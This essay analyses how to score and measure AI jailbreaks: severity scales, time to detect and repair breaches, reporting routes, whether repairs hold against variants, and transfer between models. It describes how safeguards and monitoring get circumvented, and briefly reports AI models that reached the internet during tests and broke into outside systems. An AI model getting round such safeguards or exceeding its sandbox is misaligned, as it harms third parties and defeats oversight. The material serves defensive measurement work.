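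If a sceptical reviewer gave the jailbreak even 1 point for capability gain, the other factors would also affect its rating. The jailbreak revealed several vulnerabilities, so its breadth was probably above zero. Its ease of weaponization is hard to judge from public accounts, though requests that resemble routine defensive work don't seem to need much skill. Its discoverability is even harder to judge. Under the draft, a jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score 0, but a technique so easy to find that it "might as well be public" gets the full score. If several companies found bypasses within days of release, as CNAS reports, the full score may fit better. The facts support an exact rating only if Anthropic's comparison is right, in which case the rating is CJS-0.

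The same event looks very different under Common Criteria. If Amazon's researchers began when Fable 5 was released, they took no more than three days. Even if they included several kinds of expert, their attack would score at most 9 points under the assumptions used for AISI's team, so the safeguard would get no rating. The results differ because Common Criteria scores how hard an attack is, while the CJS scale mostly scores how much it matters. An easy attack that obtains something harmless therefore reveals a weak point in the safeguard under Common Criteria but counts as a minor incident on the CJS scale.

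The comparison with other models could also mislead if every company used it. Suppose five companies' models can all be jailbroken into giving the same dangerous help. If each company counts the other four models as existing tools, each can report a capability gain of zero, and no jailbreak would be rated serious. Assessors can avoid this by counting only what other models provide without a jailbreak.

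### "Reliably" and "sustainably" on these scales

While Fable 5 was still unavailable, CNAS proposed four factors for the government to use. *Universality* and *unlocks* resemble Anthropic's breadth and capability gain, and *diffusion* covers how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak. The fourth, *depth*, is new and distinguishes a jailbreak that works for one question from one that keeps working through a long conversation or an extended task the model carries out by itself.

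| Property of the attack | Common Criteria | CJS scale | CNAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of finding it | Time, expertise, knowledge, equipment | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| Difficulty of repeating it | Scored separately for smartcards | Ease of weaponization | Diffusion |
| Access the attacker needs | Window of opportunity | None | None |
| Range of tasks it works on | None | Breadth | Universality |
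| Length of task it survives | None | None | Depth |
| Gain over existing tools | None | Capability gain | Unlocks |

Depth matters when scoring Fable 5's safeguards. CNAS, citing the model's system card, reports that AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours but needed days to extend it to longer agentic tasks. A scale without depth could record only one of those times, although a cyberattack is more likely to need a jailbreak that works on the longer tasks.

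Anthropic's scale measures part of "reliably", but spreads it across separate scores. Breadth covers how many kinds of task the jailbreak works on. Capability gain is lower if many of the answers are wrong and only an expert could pick out the good ones. In the June outline, ease of weaponization is high when the jailbreak works on the first or second try and low when it takes many retries. An assessor can roughly judge reliability from the four scores, but not from the final level alone. Suppose one jailbreak scores 3 for capability gain and 1 for everything else, while another scores 3 for ease and 1 for everything else. Both total 6, although the first gives an attacker powerful help after many retries and the second gives modest help almost every time.

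Adding these scores is, in principle, easier to justify than adding Common Criteria points. If each step on any factor multiplied the danger by the same amount, adding steps would correspond to multiplying their effects, which suits a scale whose levels are meant to be exponential. But Anthropic would have to show that a step in breadth raises the danger about as much as a step in capability gain. Until someone shows this, developers should publish the four scores alongside the level.

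The scale barely accounts for how long a circumvention can be sustained. Two jailbreaks with the same four scores get the same initial level even if the developer closes one in two hours and the other stays open for two months. An assessor can raise the level when no repair is possible in the near term, but this depends on the assessor's judgement. The scale also leaves out account bans, identity checks and anything else that limits how long one person keeps access. Common Criteria does award points for a difficult window of opportunity, but it scores the access needed for one successful attack, not for a project that needs help over several months.

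The two scales also rate different things. A Common Criteria laboratory rates a product by the easiest attack it finds, whereas an assessor using the CJS scale rates one jailbreak at a time. Anthropic's commitment concerns the safeguards as a whole, so a developer would still have to use its list of rated jailbreaks to assess the whole. It could report how many jailbreaks at each level testers and attackers found in a year, how much skilled work each one took, and how many hours each one worked. These figures would distinguish a safeguard with one CJS-3 jailbreak that worked for an afternoon from a safeguard with ten that each worked for a month, though both have the same highest severity rating.

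## How fast breaches are detected and closed

Designers of physical protection call a barrier, such as a safe, adequate if it delays an intruder after detection for longer than the guards take to respond. Delay before detection doesn't count because nobody is on the way yet. A developer that hosts an AI model can similarly compare how much longer an attacker needs the model after the developer notices a jailbreak with how long the developer takes to close it. Developers have published very few of the figures needed for this comparison.

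### Timely detection at nuclear sites

Mary Lynn Garcia's textbook *The Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* explains the method that Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, developed for nuclear sites. Analysts divide an intruder's path into steps. For each step, they estimate the chance that sensors detect the intruder there and the delay that would still remain. Here is an invented path to a store of nuclear material:

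| Step | Chance of detection | Delay remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Fence | 50% | 8 minutes |
| Building door | 60% | 6 minutes |
| Vault door | 90% | 3 minutes |

Suppose that guards need five minutes to respond. An alarm at the vault door comes too late, so only the fence and the building door count. The chance of an alarm at one or the other is

1 − (0.5 × 0.4) = 80%.

Sensors detect 98% of intruders somewhere on the path, but 18% of intruders set off an alarm only at the vault door, too late for the guards to arrive before the theft.

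Sandia's EASI calculation (Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption) adds the chance that the alarm message reaches the guards and treats all the times as uncertain. If the message gets through 95% of the time, and the remaining delays and the response time each have a standard deviation of 30%, the chance of stopping the intruder is

0.95 × [(0.50 × 0.86) + (0.30 × 0.67) + (0.18 × 0.13)] = 62%.

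In each pair, the left number is the chance that the first alarm comes at that step, and the right number is the chance that the guards then arrive in time. The result is well below 80%, mainly because one spare minute at the building door is often not enough.

Winn Schwartau applied the idea to computers in *Time Based Security* (1999). A system is secure if

P > D + R,

where P is the time its protection holds, D the time to detect an attack and R the time to react. If the protection fails at once, so that P is zero, the system is exposed for D + R. That is the position of a developer when an attacker copies a working jailbreak. Anthropic's promise in 2023 to repair jailbreaks within half the time that serious harm would take had a similar form, but it covered only newly discovered jailbreaks and so left out D.

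### What is left to protect once a jailbreak works

An attacker on a hosted model has to find a jailbreak and then get all the help the project requires. Both steps take time, but detection is much more useful while the attacker is still looking for a jailbreak.

AISI's team needed six hours to break GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. If monitoring had flagged the blocked attempts after one hour, a reviewer would have had five hours to ban the account before the safeguards were broken, so a review that took a day would have been too late. Even a timely ban has limited value, because the attacker can open another account and continue with everything learned so far.

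Once the jailbreak works, the only remaining delay is the time the attacker needs to finish the project. In its safeguards report of May 2025, Anthropic assumes that non-experts would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. If a project needs help spread evenly over 30 days, and the developer takes five days to detect the jailbreak and five more to repair it, the attacker gets a third of the help. But participants in Anthropic's bounties sent about 100 requests an hour, so an attacker in a hurry could ask dozens of questions in an afternoon, and a repair the next morning would come too late.

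Anthropic concedes that a user might quickly get a detailed plan and carry it out without the model. It thinks people with months to spend would benefit far more from sustained advice, but does not claim to be confident about this. The value of fast repair depends heavily on whether this is right. A ten-day repair stops most of the help if a weapon takes months of advice, but hardly any repair would be fast enough if an afternoon of advice is sufficient. In that case, the developer would have to stop the attacker while they were still looking for a way past the safeguards.

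### When each clock starts and stops

A developer can describe the same breach as fast or slow by choosing which events to measure between. This invented breach has six:

| Event | What marks it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| First working use | An attacker gets harmful help | 1 March |
| Detection | A monitor flags it or an outside report arrives | 13 March |
| Confirmation | Staff reproduce the jailbreak | 15 March |
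| Interim block | Staff ban accounts or add a temporary filter | 16 March |
| Retrained classifier | The new version goes live | 22 March |
| Verified closure | Tests fail on every platform that offers the model | 29 March |

The response latency, from first working use to verified closure, is 28 days, with 12 days of detection time and 16 of repair time. The developer could truthfully report shorter times, because it blocked the jailbreak within a day of confirming it and deployed a new classifier nine days after detection.

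Two of these events, detection and the interim block, need careful definition. An automatic flag that nobody reads should not count as detection, since no response can begin. An interim block may stop one person but nobody else. If staff ban the only known user on 16 March, that user's access has lasted 15 days, but the jailbreak still works for others until the new classifier is live. A temporary filter that applies to everyone would end the exposure earlier, if it works. In its October 2024 plan, Anthropic described such a stopgap, strengthening the model's instructions when an immediate repair was impossible, but did not commit to any times. The most complete interim block is to take the model offline, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 for 18 days.

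An incident from spring 2026 shows how much a measured response time depends on whether the count starts when a breach opens or when the company learns of it. A few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key that gave them access to Anthropic models outside their assigned work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the route the same day. The route had been open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without classifiers to block biological requests. The 90 minutes are good evidence of how quickly Anthropic's staff react, but an outsider's tip had alerted them, so the incident gives little reason to trust the company's own detection.

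Developers could publish all six dates for each serious jailbreak without revealing how it worked. If they can't establish the date of first use, they should give the date of the earliest use found in the logs and state how far back the logs go.

### Published repair times

In an experiment described in the May 2025 report, Anthropic staff needed 30 to 40 minutes to create a new classifier from examples of jailbreaks and one to two hours to evaluate it. Deploying it could take days more. Anthropic writes that it can often make such adjustments in 1 to 10 days, while attacks that reveal a fundamental weakness may require new defences that take weeks or months. Creating and evaluating the classifier is evidently a small part of the delay. If a classifier is ready in three hours but goes live after ten days, over 98% of the time goes on other steps, such as confirming the reported jailbreak,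 assessing the effect on honest users and releasing the change.

These are estimates of what Anthropic can do, not deadlines. The report's only deadline gives Anthropic 30 days to investigate and take "appropriate corrective action" after learning of a change that could materially weaken its argument for the safeguards. That action need not include closing a particular jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues also allow 30 days for a response in their example safety case.

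Anthropic also forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every 5 to 10. This depends on how often such jailbreaks appear and how long they last, so an assessor needs both numbers to check the forecast. If each jailbreak lasts 10 days, a new one can appear no more than about once every 50 to 100 days. If each lasts 60 days, a new one can appear no more than about once every 300 to 600 days.

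In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that it knew of no public universal jailbreak since May 2025, which is better than the forecast. The jailbreaks it learned of privately, through its bounty and outside red teams, "took longer to remediate than we had hoped", though it had repaired all but the most recent. Anthropic did not say how long the repairs took or how long it had hoped they would take, but promised to return to the subject in its next risk report. That report came out in August, and two detailed accounts of it, one in The Next Web and the other Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), do not mention a repair time for jailbreaks.

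The private cases are the better test of repair speed because they are the only ones that occurred. Their repairs may have been slower than they would be in a public emergency, since Anthropic considers a jailbreak's public availability when deciding how fast to respond. That is a sensible way to set priorities if nobody else knows the jailbreak, but the developer usually can't be sure of that.

AISI could not verify the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards, so it is not confirmed that OpenAI finished repairing them. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports how often the model refuses known jailbreaks, but that rate doesn't show how long the company takes to stop a new one.

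### Eleven months without filters

In the longest exposure that Anthropic has disclosed, its classifiers against biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate the answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these classifiers, until April 2026, and involved no jailbreak. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, and most could hold open-ended conversations. Anthropic concluded that before April 2026 someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of these vendors.

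The cause was a marker intended for internal traffic. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the mistake removed a safeguard along with the records that might have revealed its absence.

Afterwards, Anthropic used its model Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything people had typed during those months. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from red-teaming exercises and 62 from other sources. Staff read all 62, plus 30 chosen at random from the red-teaming exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

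That conclusion is reasonable, but it is based on less reading than it may seem. If staff read 30 of 378 conversations and find no misuse, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 35 of the 378 involve misuse. Red-teaming was also the role Anthropic thought an attacker could probably have been hired for, and it would have been the best cover for asking dangerous questions. Reading all 378 would have taken about four times the work of reading the 92 that staff did read.

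The gap also affects how to interpret Anthropic's forecast. In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that if its output classifiers were down and this let harmful requests get answers, it would treat this as somewhat akin to, though worse than, a period with a universal jailbreak available. It expected such periods to be rare. For the contractors on these platforms, the period lasted eleven months. Because only they had access, this doesn't contradict a forecast about public jailbreaks, but a count of known jailbreaks would not include this gap.

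In August Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low", and wrote that similar unknown problems were now more likely. Mowshowitz agrees that this is the right worry. He adds that if someone claimed to have got past the classifiers, he would suspect that they had gone around them rather than found a jailbreak.

### Why detection time is the hardest to measure

A developer can measure repair time from its own records, because repair starts when staff learn of the breach. Detection time is harder to measure because it starts when the breach is first used, which nobody notices at the time. Someone has to discover the breach later and trace it back to that first use. The average therefore leaves out breaches that are never discovered, which are the ones that last longest.

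Published lists of misuse have the same bias. Anthropic (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in its September threat intelligence report. Readers can't tell from a longer list whether more people misused the models or Anthropic caught a larger share of them.

Even complete records don't help if nobody examines them. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during tests and broken into the systems of three organisations. According to a letter from the office of US Representative Casar, the earliest case dated from April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began searching its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. These incidents weren't jailbreaks, but a jailbreak could also go unnoticed in a developer's logs.

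Developers also have to keep logs for long enough. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary from a cybersecurity perspective, notes that the company is moving towards keeping data for 30 days so that it can detect misuse spread over many requests. A developer that deletes records after 30 days can't trace a breach back further than that, and if the earliest use it finds is near the limit, the actual first use may have been much earlier. Longer retention would improve the measurement but reduce users' privacy.

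Anthropic changed its methods between its two reports in a way that makes detection harder to judge. In 2025 it planned to find jailbreaks in use by running slower, more powerful classifiers after the fact. By February 2026 it had given this monitoring less priority because the results were not "actionable enough". It relied on its bounty, which averaged more than 100 active participants a month, on outside red teams, and on contractors who search public and criminal forums. These can all show that a jailbreak exists, but none is well placed to notice one that a single attacker has found and keeps secret.

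Anthropic argued in 2025 that an attacker would have to find such a jailbreak well before bounty participants or people who post jailbreaks publicly did. Detection time is then the time until someone else finds the same jailbreak, which could be short for an obvious technique and very long for an unusual one. It also depends on how many capable people are searching. Mowshowitz reads the August report to mean that AISI is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources are. If so, detection depended heavily on one outside team.

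### Testing detection with planted jailbreaks

A developer can estimate its detection time by staging breaches whose starting times it knows. Testers use working jailbreaks from accounts that look ordinary, and the staff who monitor traffic don't know which accounts are the testers'. They record how long each breach goes unnoticed. The jailbreaks can request harmless stand-ins for dangerous information, as long as the monitoring treats both alike.

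Suppose that testers plant 20 jailbreaks and wait 30 days. Staff notice 12 of them, after five days on average, and miss the other eight. A report of "five days to detection" would be misleading, because the missed jailbreaks also ran undetected for 30 days each. If the chance of detection is the same every day, the average detection time is

[(12 × 5) + (8 × 30)] / 12 = 25 days.

The chance of detection is unlikely to be constant, because some jailbreaks are probably much easier to notice than others. It would be safer to publish the share of jailbreaks that staff noticed within a day, a week and a month. In this test, staff noticed 60% within a month.

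Anthropic planned a test close to this in 2025. It intended to run its monitoring classifiers on bounty traffic to see how well they identified people who were getting past the defences. This design takes little extra work, since participants supply the jailbreaks anyway. But bounty traffic consists almost entirely of attacks, so a monitor that flags everyone would appear perfect. Testers need to mix the attacks into ordinary traffic and report false alarms as well. The section on this monitoring in Anthropic's February 2026 report gives no detection rate.

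Known jailbreaks also make the test too easy if developers have trained the monitors on them. Testers could instead replay each newly reported jailbreak through the monitors before anyone trains on it. This would more closely measure how the monitors perform against a new attack, and would delay the repair only slightly.

Planted tests measure detection only on the platforms where they are run. By February 2026, Anthropic was regularly sending identical prompts to its own platform and to those of Amazon and Google to check that the classifiers blocked the same content on each. Running this test on the feedback platforms could have exposed their missing filters within a day or so, but Anthropic hadn't counted those platforms as a place where misuse could occur, so it wasn't checking them. Developers should therefore base the list of platforms to test on records of where the model runs, not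 on a list of known risks.

Developers can also estimate how many jailbreaks they miss by comparing those their monitoring finds with those outsiders report. Suppose monitoring finds 20 jailbreaks in a year, outsiders report 15, and five appear in both sets. Monitoring has then found a third of the jailbreaks that outsiders reported. If it finds a third of all jailbreaks, there were about 60, and the two sources together missed about 30. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake. For jailbreaks, the estimated total is usually too low, because both sources are likely to find the conspicuous ones and miss the inconspicuous ones.

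### Reporting a jailbreak from outside

Outsiders often notice a breach before the developer does, so detection time depends partly on how easy it is to report one. The reporting routes Anthropic lists include a bounty run through the company HackerOne, an email address for safety reports and informal contact. In August 2026, Gleave and Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, wrote that they had found only OpenAI and Anthropic had any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from any programmes they had for reporting security flaws.

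In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed a report of a universal jailbreak to the address SpaceXAI gives for problems with its models. The email included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. The only reply was automatic. SpaceXAI may have fixed the jailbreak without replying, but outsiders cannot tell when the company read the report or whether it acted.

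Google told users that jailbreaks don't suit such programmes because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Its products instead have buttons that let users label an answer unsafe but not explain the technique. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute Google's reason, arguing that developers can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Anthropic's figures partly support both sides, since a classifier takes hours to build for many jailbreaks but a fundamental weakness takes months of work. Even when a repair takes months, it helps to know about the jailbreak on the first day because the developer can add an interim block or watch for its use.

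The two authors suggest that companies may also fear liability, because a written report could later help an injured person prove that the company knew of a danger. This fear could explain some of the silence, but an understaffed team would be just as silent, and the authors have no direct evidence of any company's motive.

OpenAI and Anthropic require participants in their biological and chemical weapons bounties to sign secrecy agreements. The agreements serve a legitimate purpose, since publishing a jailbreak before it is fixed would let anyone use it. But Anthropic's also covers jailbreaks it has already fixed, and OpenAI's covers all findings and communications. Participants know when they reported a jailbreak and may be able to see when it stops working, so they could supply the missing repair times if the agreements let them. The agreements also don't make clear whether a participant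 who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may warn the other companies. If not, those companies could remain unaware of the jailbreak even after the first has fixed it.

Anthropic handles cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 more openly. Anyone can report one without signing a non-disclosure agreement. They can also tell other affected companies, and can publish the finding after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. The programme doesn't pay for reports, which may discourage the people most able to find serious flaws.

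Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would accept reports all year, grade them by a common standard and notify every affected developer at once. Researchers would keep the details private for a limited period while developers fixed the flaws. The clearinghouse would then publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long each took to fix. They model the clearinghouse on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into that centre's process.

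Gleave's organisation tests models for developers, so he has an interest in more outside scrutiny, but the proposal would fix a weakness in the evidence. Every company's repair time would be counted from when the clearinghouse sent the report, and someone other than the developer could verify that the breach was closed. The figures would leave out the time before anyone reported the problem. The clearinghouse would also need strong security, because attackers would want to steal its collection of working jailbreaks.

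The published times would need to include reports that are still open. Otherwise, a company that fixed its easy jailbreaks in two days and ignored the hard ones would have a misleadingly short average. Under such a system, Barton-Cooper's report to SpaceXAI would have been listed by August 2026 as having no confirmed repair after about ten months.

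## Whether a closed breach stays closed

After a developer closes a jailbreak, the attacker may need two months to find another, or may only need to reword the old one. Repeat exploitability measures this difference. Response latency measures how long the attacker had access before the fix, but a developer that closes every jailbreak within a day still has a weak safeguard if the attacker regains access the next day.

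### Three tests of a repair

A tester can attack the repaired system in three ways.

In a replay test, the tester sends the identical jailbreak with the same kind of harmful requests as before. If it still works, the repair is missing from at least one platform, or a later update has undone it. If it fails, that is much weaker evidence about the repair, because the developer may have blocked only that exact text. The number of trials also limits what the tester can conclude. If the jailbreak fails on all 72 requests in a sample, the tester can be 95% confident only that it now works on fewer than about 4% of similar requests.

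In a variant test, a program mechanically alters the jailbreak to produce perhaps 1,000 versions and sends them all without adjusting to the model's responses. If many succeed, the repair blocks the original prompt but doesn't fix the weakness it exploited. Someone other than the developer should set the rules for making the variants, since a developer might choose changes that its classifier already catches.

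In a fresh-search test, the attacker who found the original jailbreak starts again, with everything learned the first time, and stops at any jailbreak that meets the original success threshold. Suppose the first jailbreak took 40 hours to find and the next takes six. The repair has then set the attacker back only six hours, even if the old jailbreak and all its variants no longer work. Because the attacker now knows the system, the drop from 40 hours to six doesn't mean that the repair weakened the safeguard. To separate the effect of the repair from the effect of experience, the developer can have an equally experienced attacker continue against the unrepaired version, with the old jailbreak and its variants ruled out. If that attacker also needs six hours, the repair has not made new jailbreaks any harder to find. If that attacker needs two hours, the repair has tripled the time needed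 to find one.

A repair can pass the replay and variant tests even though an attacker could find a new jailbreak in only six hours. The developer then has no reason to redo the repair, because the problem is the number of other weaknesses. Testing the whole safeguard therefore requires a fresh search for jailbreaks, since replay and variant tests check only the repair.

### How often patched software flaws come back

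Software companies have had this problem for much longer. Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) calls a patch complete only if it is correct, meaning nobody can exploit the flaw any more, and comprehensive, meaning it covers every place where the flaw occurs. Google's Project Zero team began an annual review of zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker has released a fix, and counted how many were variants of flaws that were already public.

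| Period | Zero-days detected in use | Variants of known flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Not given here | 25% |
| First half of 2022 | 18 | At least 9 (50%) |
| All of 2022 | 41 | 17 (41%) |

The 2020 figure comes from *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (Stone, 2021), and the half-year figure comes from Stone (2022). Eight of the 17 variants in 2022 were based on flaws that attackers had already exploited in 2020 or 2021, so the makers already knew that attackers wanted to use those flaws.

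Some of these patches would have failed a variant test. For one flaw in Windows and one in Chromium, the code behind Google's Chrome browser, the maker blocked the path that the demonstration attack took but didn't fix the underlying mistake, and attackers then reached it by another path. Apple's patch for an iOS flaw checked whether a number was too large but not whether it was too small.

Other patches worked until a later change undid them. Stone (2022) traces a flaw in WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari browser, that engineers had fixed completely in 2013. A change in 2016 brought it back, and attackers were exploiting it by 2022. Replaying the original attack in 2013 would have shown that the fix worked, so only a test repeated at every release would have caught the flaw's return. AI developers change their models and classifiers far more often than once in three years, so they should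 save every jailbreak they have closed and replay them all before each update.

A good patch also has to reach users. The chip designer ARM fixed a flaw in its graphics software in October 2022. Google found attackers exploiting the flaw on Android phones that November, but Android did not include the fix until April 2023. A developer that hosts its own model avoids most of this delay, unless the model also runs on other companies' platforms and the developer forgets to update it there.

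Variants are common among the attacks that defenders catch, but these counts don't measure how likely a particular patch is to fail. Estimating that would also require the number of patches that held, which is certainly far larger than 17. The share of variants may also be high partly because defenders look for variants of flaws they already know. Google lists this among several possible reasons for the rise since 2020. An AI developer could provide better evidence by publishing how many jailbreaks it repaired in a year and how many of those repairs a variant later defeated.

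### How long a secret flaw survives

An attacker may also have found a flaw that nobody else knows about. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the think tank RAND, examined more than 200 zero-day exploits (programs that use such flaws) from a private group's records for 2002 to 2016. On average, an exploit lasted 6.9 years after the group first found the flaw. A quarter lasted less than about 1.5 years, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. None of the characteristics the study examined, such as the type of flaw or the platform, reliably predicted which exploits would last.

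Outsiders seldom found the same flaws. They discovered and disclosed a median of 5.76% of the group's stock over a year, and 0.87% over 90 days. If jailbreaks were rediscovered as rarely, a developer relying on bounty participants to find an attacker's private jailbreak would almost never learn of it in time. Ablon and Bogart conclude that an attacker may need only a few flaws in reserve.

Jailbreaks probably don't last nearly as long as software exploits, because developers replace whole models within months and many people search the same few systems at once. In the RAND data, the exploits that the group had bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average, perhaps because more people knew of them. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the RAND collection is small and possibly unrepresentative, and that the study counts flaws that become public, whereas critics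 of government secrecy worry more about rivals who find flaws and keep quiet. Google reported in 2023 that independent discoveries of the same flaw seemed to be growing more frequent, though it could not measure the rate.

Bounty organisers could measure the rediscovery rate for jailbreaks by checking how often a second participant later reports the same one. If this seldom happens, attackers can keep some jailbreaks in reserve with little risk that someone else will report them.

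### Training on a few examples of a jailbreak

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the best experimental evidence on variants of jailbreaks. The researchers assumed that some jailbreaks would always get through and measured how well a developer could block the rest of the family after seeing one. They tested six attack strategies on three models, each with a classifier that screened prompts. For each strategy, another AI model wrote 1,000 imitations of a single successful example, and the researchers trained the classifier on them.

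The best of the five methods they tried cut the success rate of new attacks with the same strategies by a factor of more than 240, and that of variants the classifier had not seen by a factor of more than 15. Much of the reduction came from the imitations, which lowered the average success rate across both kinds of attack from 12% to about 1.3%. The researchers also adjusted the classifier to refuse about as many prompts as before, so greater strictness does not explain the reduction.

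A fifteenfold cut gives limited protection if attackers can retry without limit. A variant that used to work 75% of the time would now work 5% of the time, but 14 independent attempts would still give an attacker about an even chance of at least one success. Peng and colleagues also chose the variants before they trained the classifier, so their experiment covers the variant test but not the fresh search. A real attacker would see what the new classifier blocked and adapt, and they acknowledge that attackers who knew the method might design attacks around it.

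Later systems automate more of the repair work. According to *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), existing classifiers blocked as few as 12% of jailbreaks of kinds they had not trained on. The researchers' own system detected unfamiliar prompts, trained on them, and blocked every attack in its test after a median of two updates. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested that system on six threats from real traffic. For two of them, the harmful requests looked like ordinary text, so the system never detected them and never started a repair.

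Ming and colleagues describe a system that has updated a commercial classifier since April 2026. The classifier belongs to Sangfor, a Chinese security company that employs two of the researchers. When staff confirm a new threat, the system writes about 4,000 training examples, checks them, retrains the classifier and tests the result. This takes 16 hours, or 24 if the classifier needs a second stage of training, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did it by hand. Over about two months, the system closed 14 of 15 new threats without further help. It failed twice on the other one and passed it to staff.

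Before releasing an update, the system checks that the score on every earlier threat has fallen by no more than five points. This kind of replay test would have caught the WebKit flaw. The scores below reflect both missed threats and wrongly blocked traffic, and a perfect classifier would score 100. Three of the threats disguised familiar harmful requests, and three concerned subjects that the classifier had never learned to block.

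| Threat, in order of repair | Original version | Just before its repair | Just after its repair | After all six repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Disguise | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| 2. New subject | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| 3. New subject | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| 4. New subject | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| 5. Disguise | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| 6. Disguise | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

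The repairs held through the later updates, with every threat scoring within a point of its first result after repair. But repairing earlier threats gave little protection against the next one. For threats 2 to 6, the earlier repairs together added an average of about 7 points, while the threat's own repair added about 36.

Part of that difference arises because the researchers studied only threats that had got past the classifier, which excluded any that an earlier repair had already blocked. Still, an attacker looking for a way in would make the same selection. The results suggest that good repairs can permanently close individual jailbreaks without making the next one take much longer to find. But the classifier was small and handled only single exchanges, so the repair times may not apply to the longer conversations and tasks that larger systems have to protect.

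### Jailbreaks that return or spread

A new version of a model is not always as well protected as the old one. Timm and colleagues tested expert-designed jailbreaks and found ten that were universal in biology on Grok 4.3 but none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3. The company seems to have repaired the biology safeguards specifically. A single score for the whole model would have hidden both the improvement in biology and the lack of improvement elsewhere.

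Claude Fable is a less certain example. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used an automated attacker with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories and counted a success only if at least four of five AI judges agreed. The strongest family of attacks succeeded on 5.0% of requests to Fable 5 and 8.8% of requests to the later Fable 5.1. Across all attacks, confirmed harmful answers rose from 620 to 1,282. Anthropic's own cyber test had found the two versions about equally robust, but the automated study covered a much wider range of harms, which may well explain the difference. Neither result shows whether a particular closed jailbreak reopened, which a tester could find out only by replaying the jailbreaks Anthropic had closed on Fable 5 against Fable 5.1.

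Some jailbreak techniques also work on more than one company's models. Timm and colleagues expected developers to have blocked widely shared prompts, so they usually wrote new versions based on the same ideas. Some of these building blocks raised success rates on both Grok and Gemini in every domain, while others helped on only one of the two models. This is good evidence that developers should not consider a repair finished just because the original jailbreak fails when replayed.

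Researchers have begun to predict which jailbreaks will spread between models. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) found that a jailbreak's spread depends on how well it works on the first model and how similarly the two models represent text internally. Companies don't share those internal representations, but they can compare models' behaviour. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) did this for 82 models from 24 providers, and identified susceptible models with about 98% fewer test prompts than a full evaluation. Borrowing a defence from the model that behaved most similarly also worked 4.1% better than borrowing one from the same provider.

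Before closing a jailbreak, a company could therefore warn the makers of similar models, and its repair might help them too. Without a warning, the attacker can continue on those other models. If three companies close the same jailbreak after 2, 10 and 60 days, the attacker has had access to at least one of the models for 60 days.

### How repairs and new jailbreaks combine

An illustration with invented numbers shows how much the durability of repairs matters. Suppose that a new universal jailbreak appears on average 60 days after each repair and stays open for 10 days. The attacker then has access for

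10 / (60 + 10) = 14% of the time.

If the project needs 30 days of access in total, the attacker needs three openings, which takes about 3 × 70 = 210 days. If the developer cuts the open period to 2 days, access falls to about 2 / 62 = 3% of the time. The project then needs 15 openings and takes about 15 × 62 = 930 days.

Fast repair achieves this only if the repairs hold. If the attacker can restore access within a day by varying the old jailbreak, the wait is 1 day instead of 60:

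| Wait for the next jailbreak | Open period | Share of time with access | Time to get 30 days of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 10 days | 14% | 210 days |
| 60 days | 2 days | 3% | 930 days |
| 1 day | 10 days | 91% | 33 days |
| 1 day | 2 days | 67% | 45 days |

Responding five times as fast delays the project by two years if the repairs are durable, but by 12 days if a variant can defeat them. If a developer reports only its repair time, readers can't tell which of these delays to expect.

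Some projects can't be interrupted. An attacker who has an AI agent inside a company's network may lose the foothold if the agent stops halfway. Suppose that such a project needs 14 unbroken days, and that open periods are exponentially distributed, meaning that a jailbreak's chance of closing tomorrow is the same however long it has been open. The share of openings that last at least 14 days is

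e^(−14/10) = 25% if the average is 10 days

e^(−14/2) = 0.1% if the average is 2 days.

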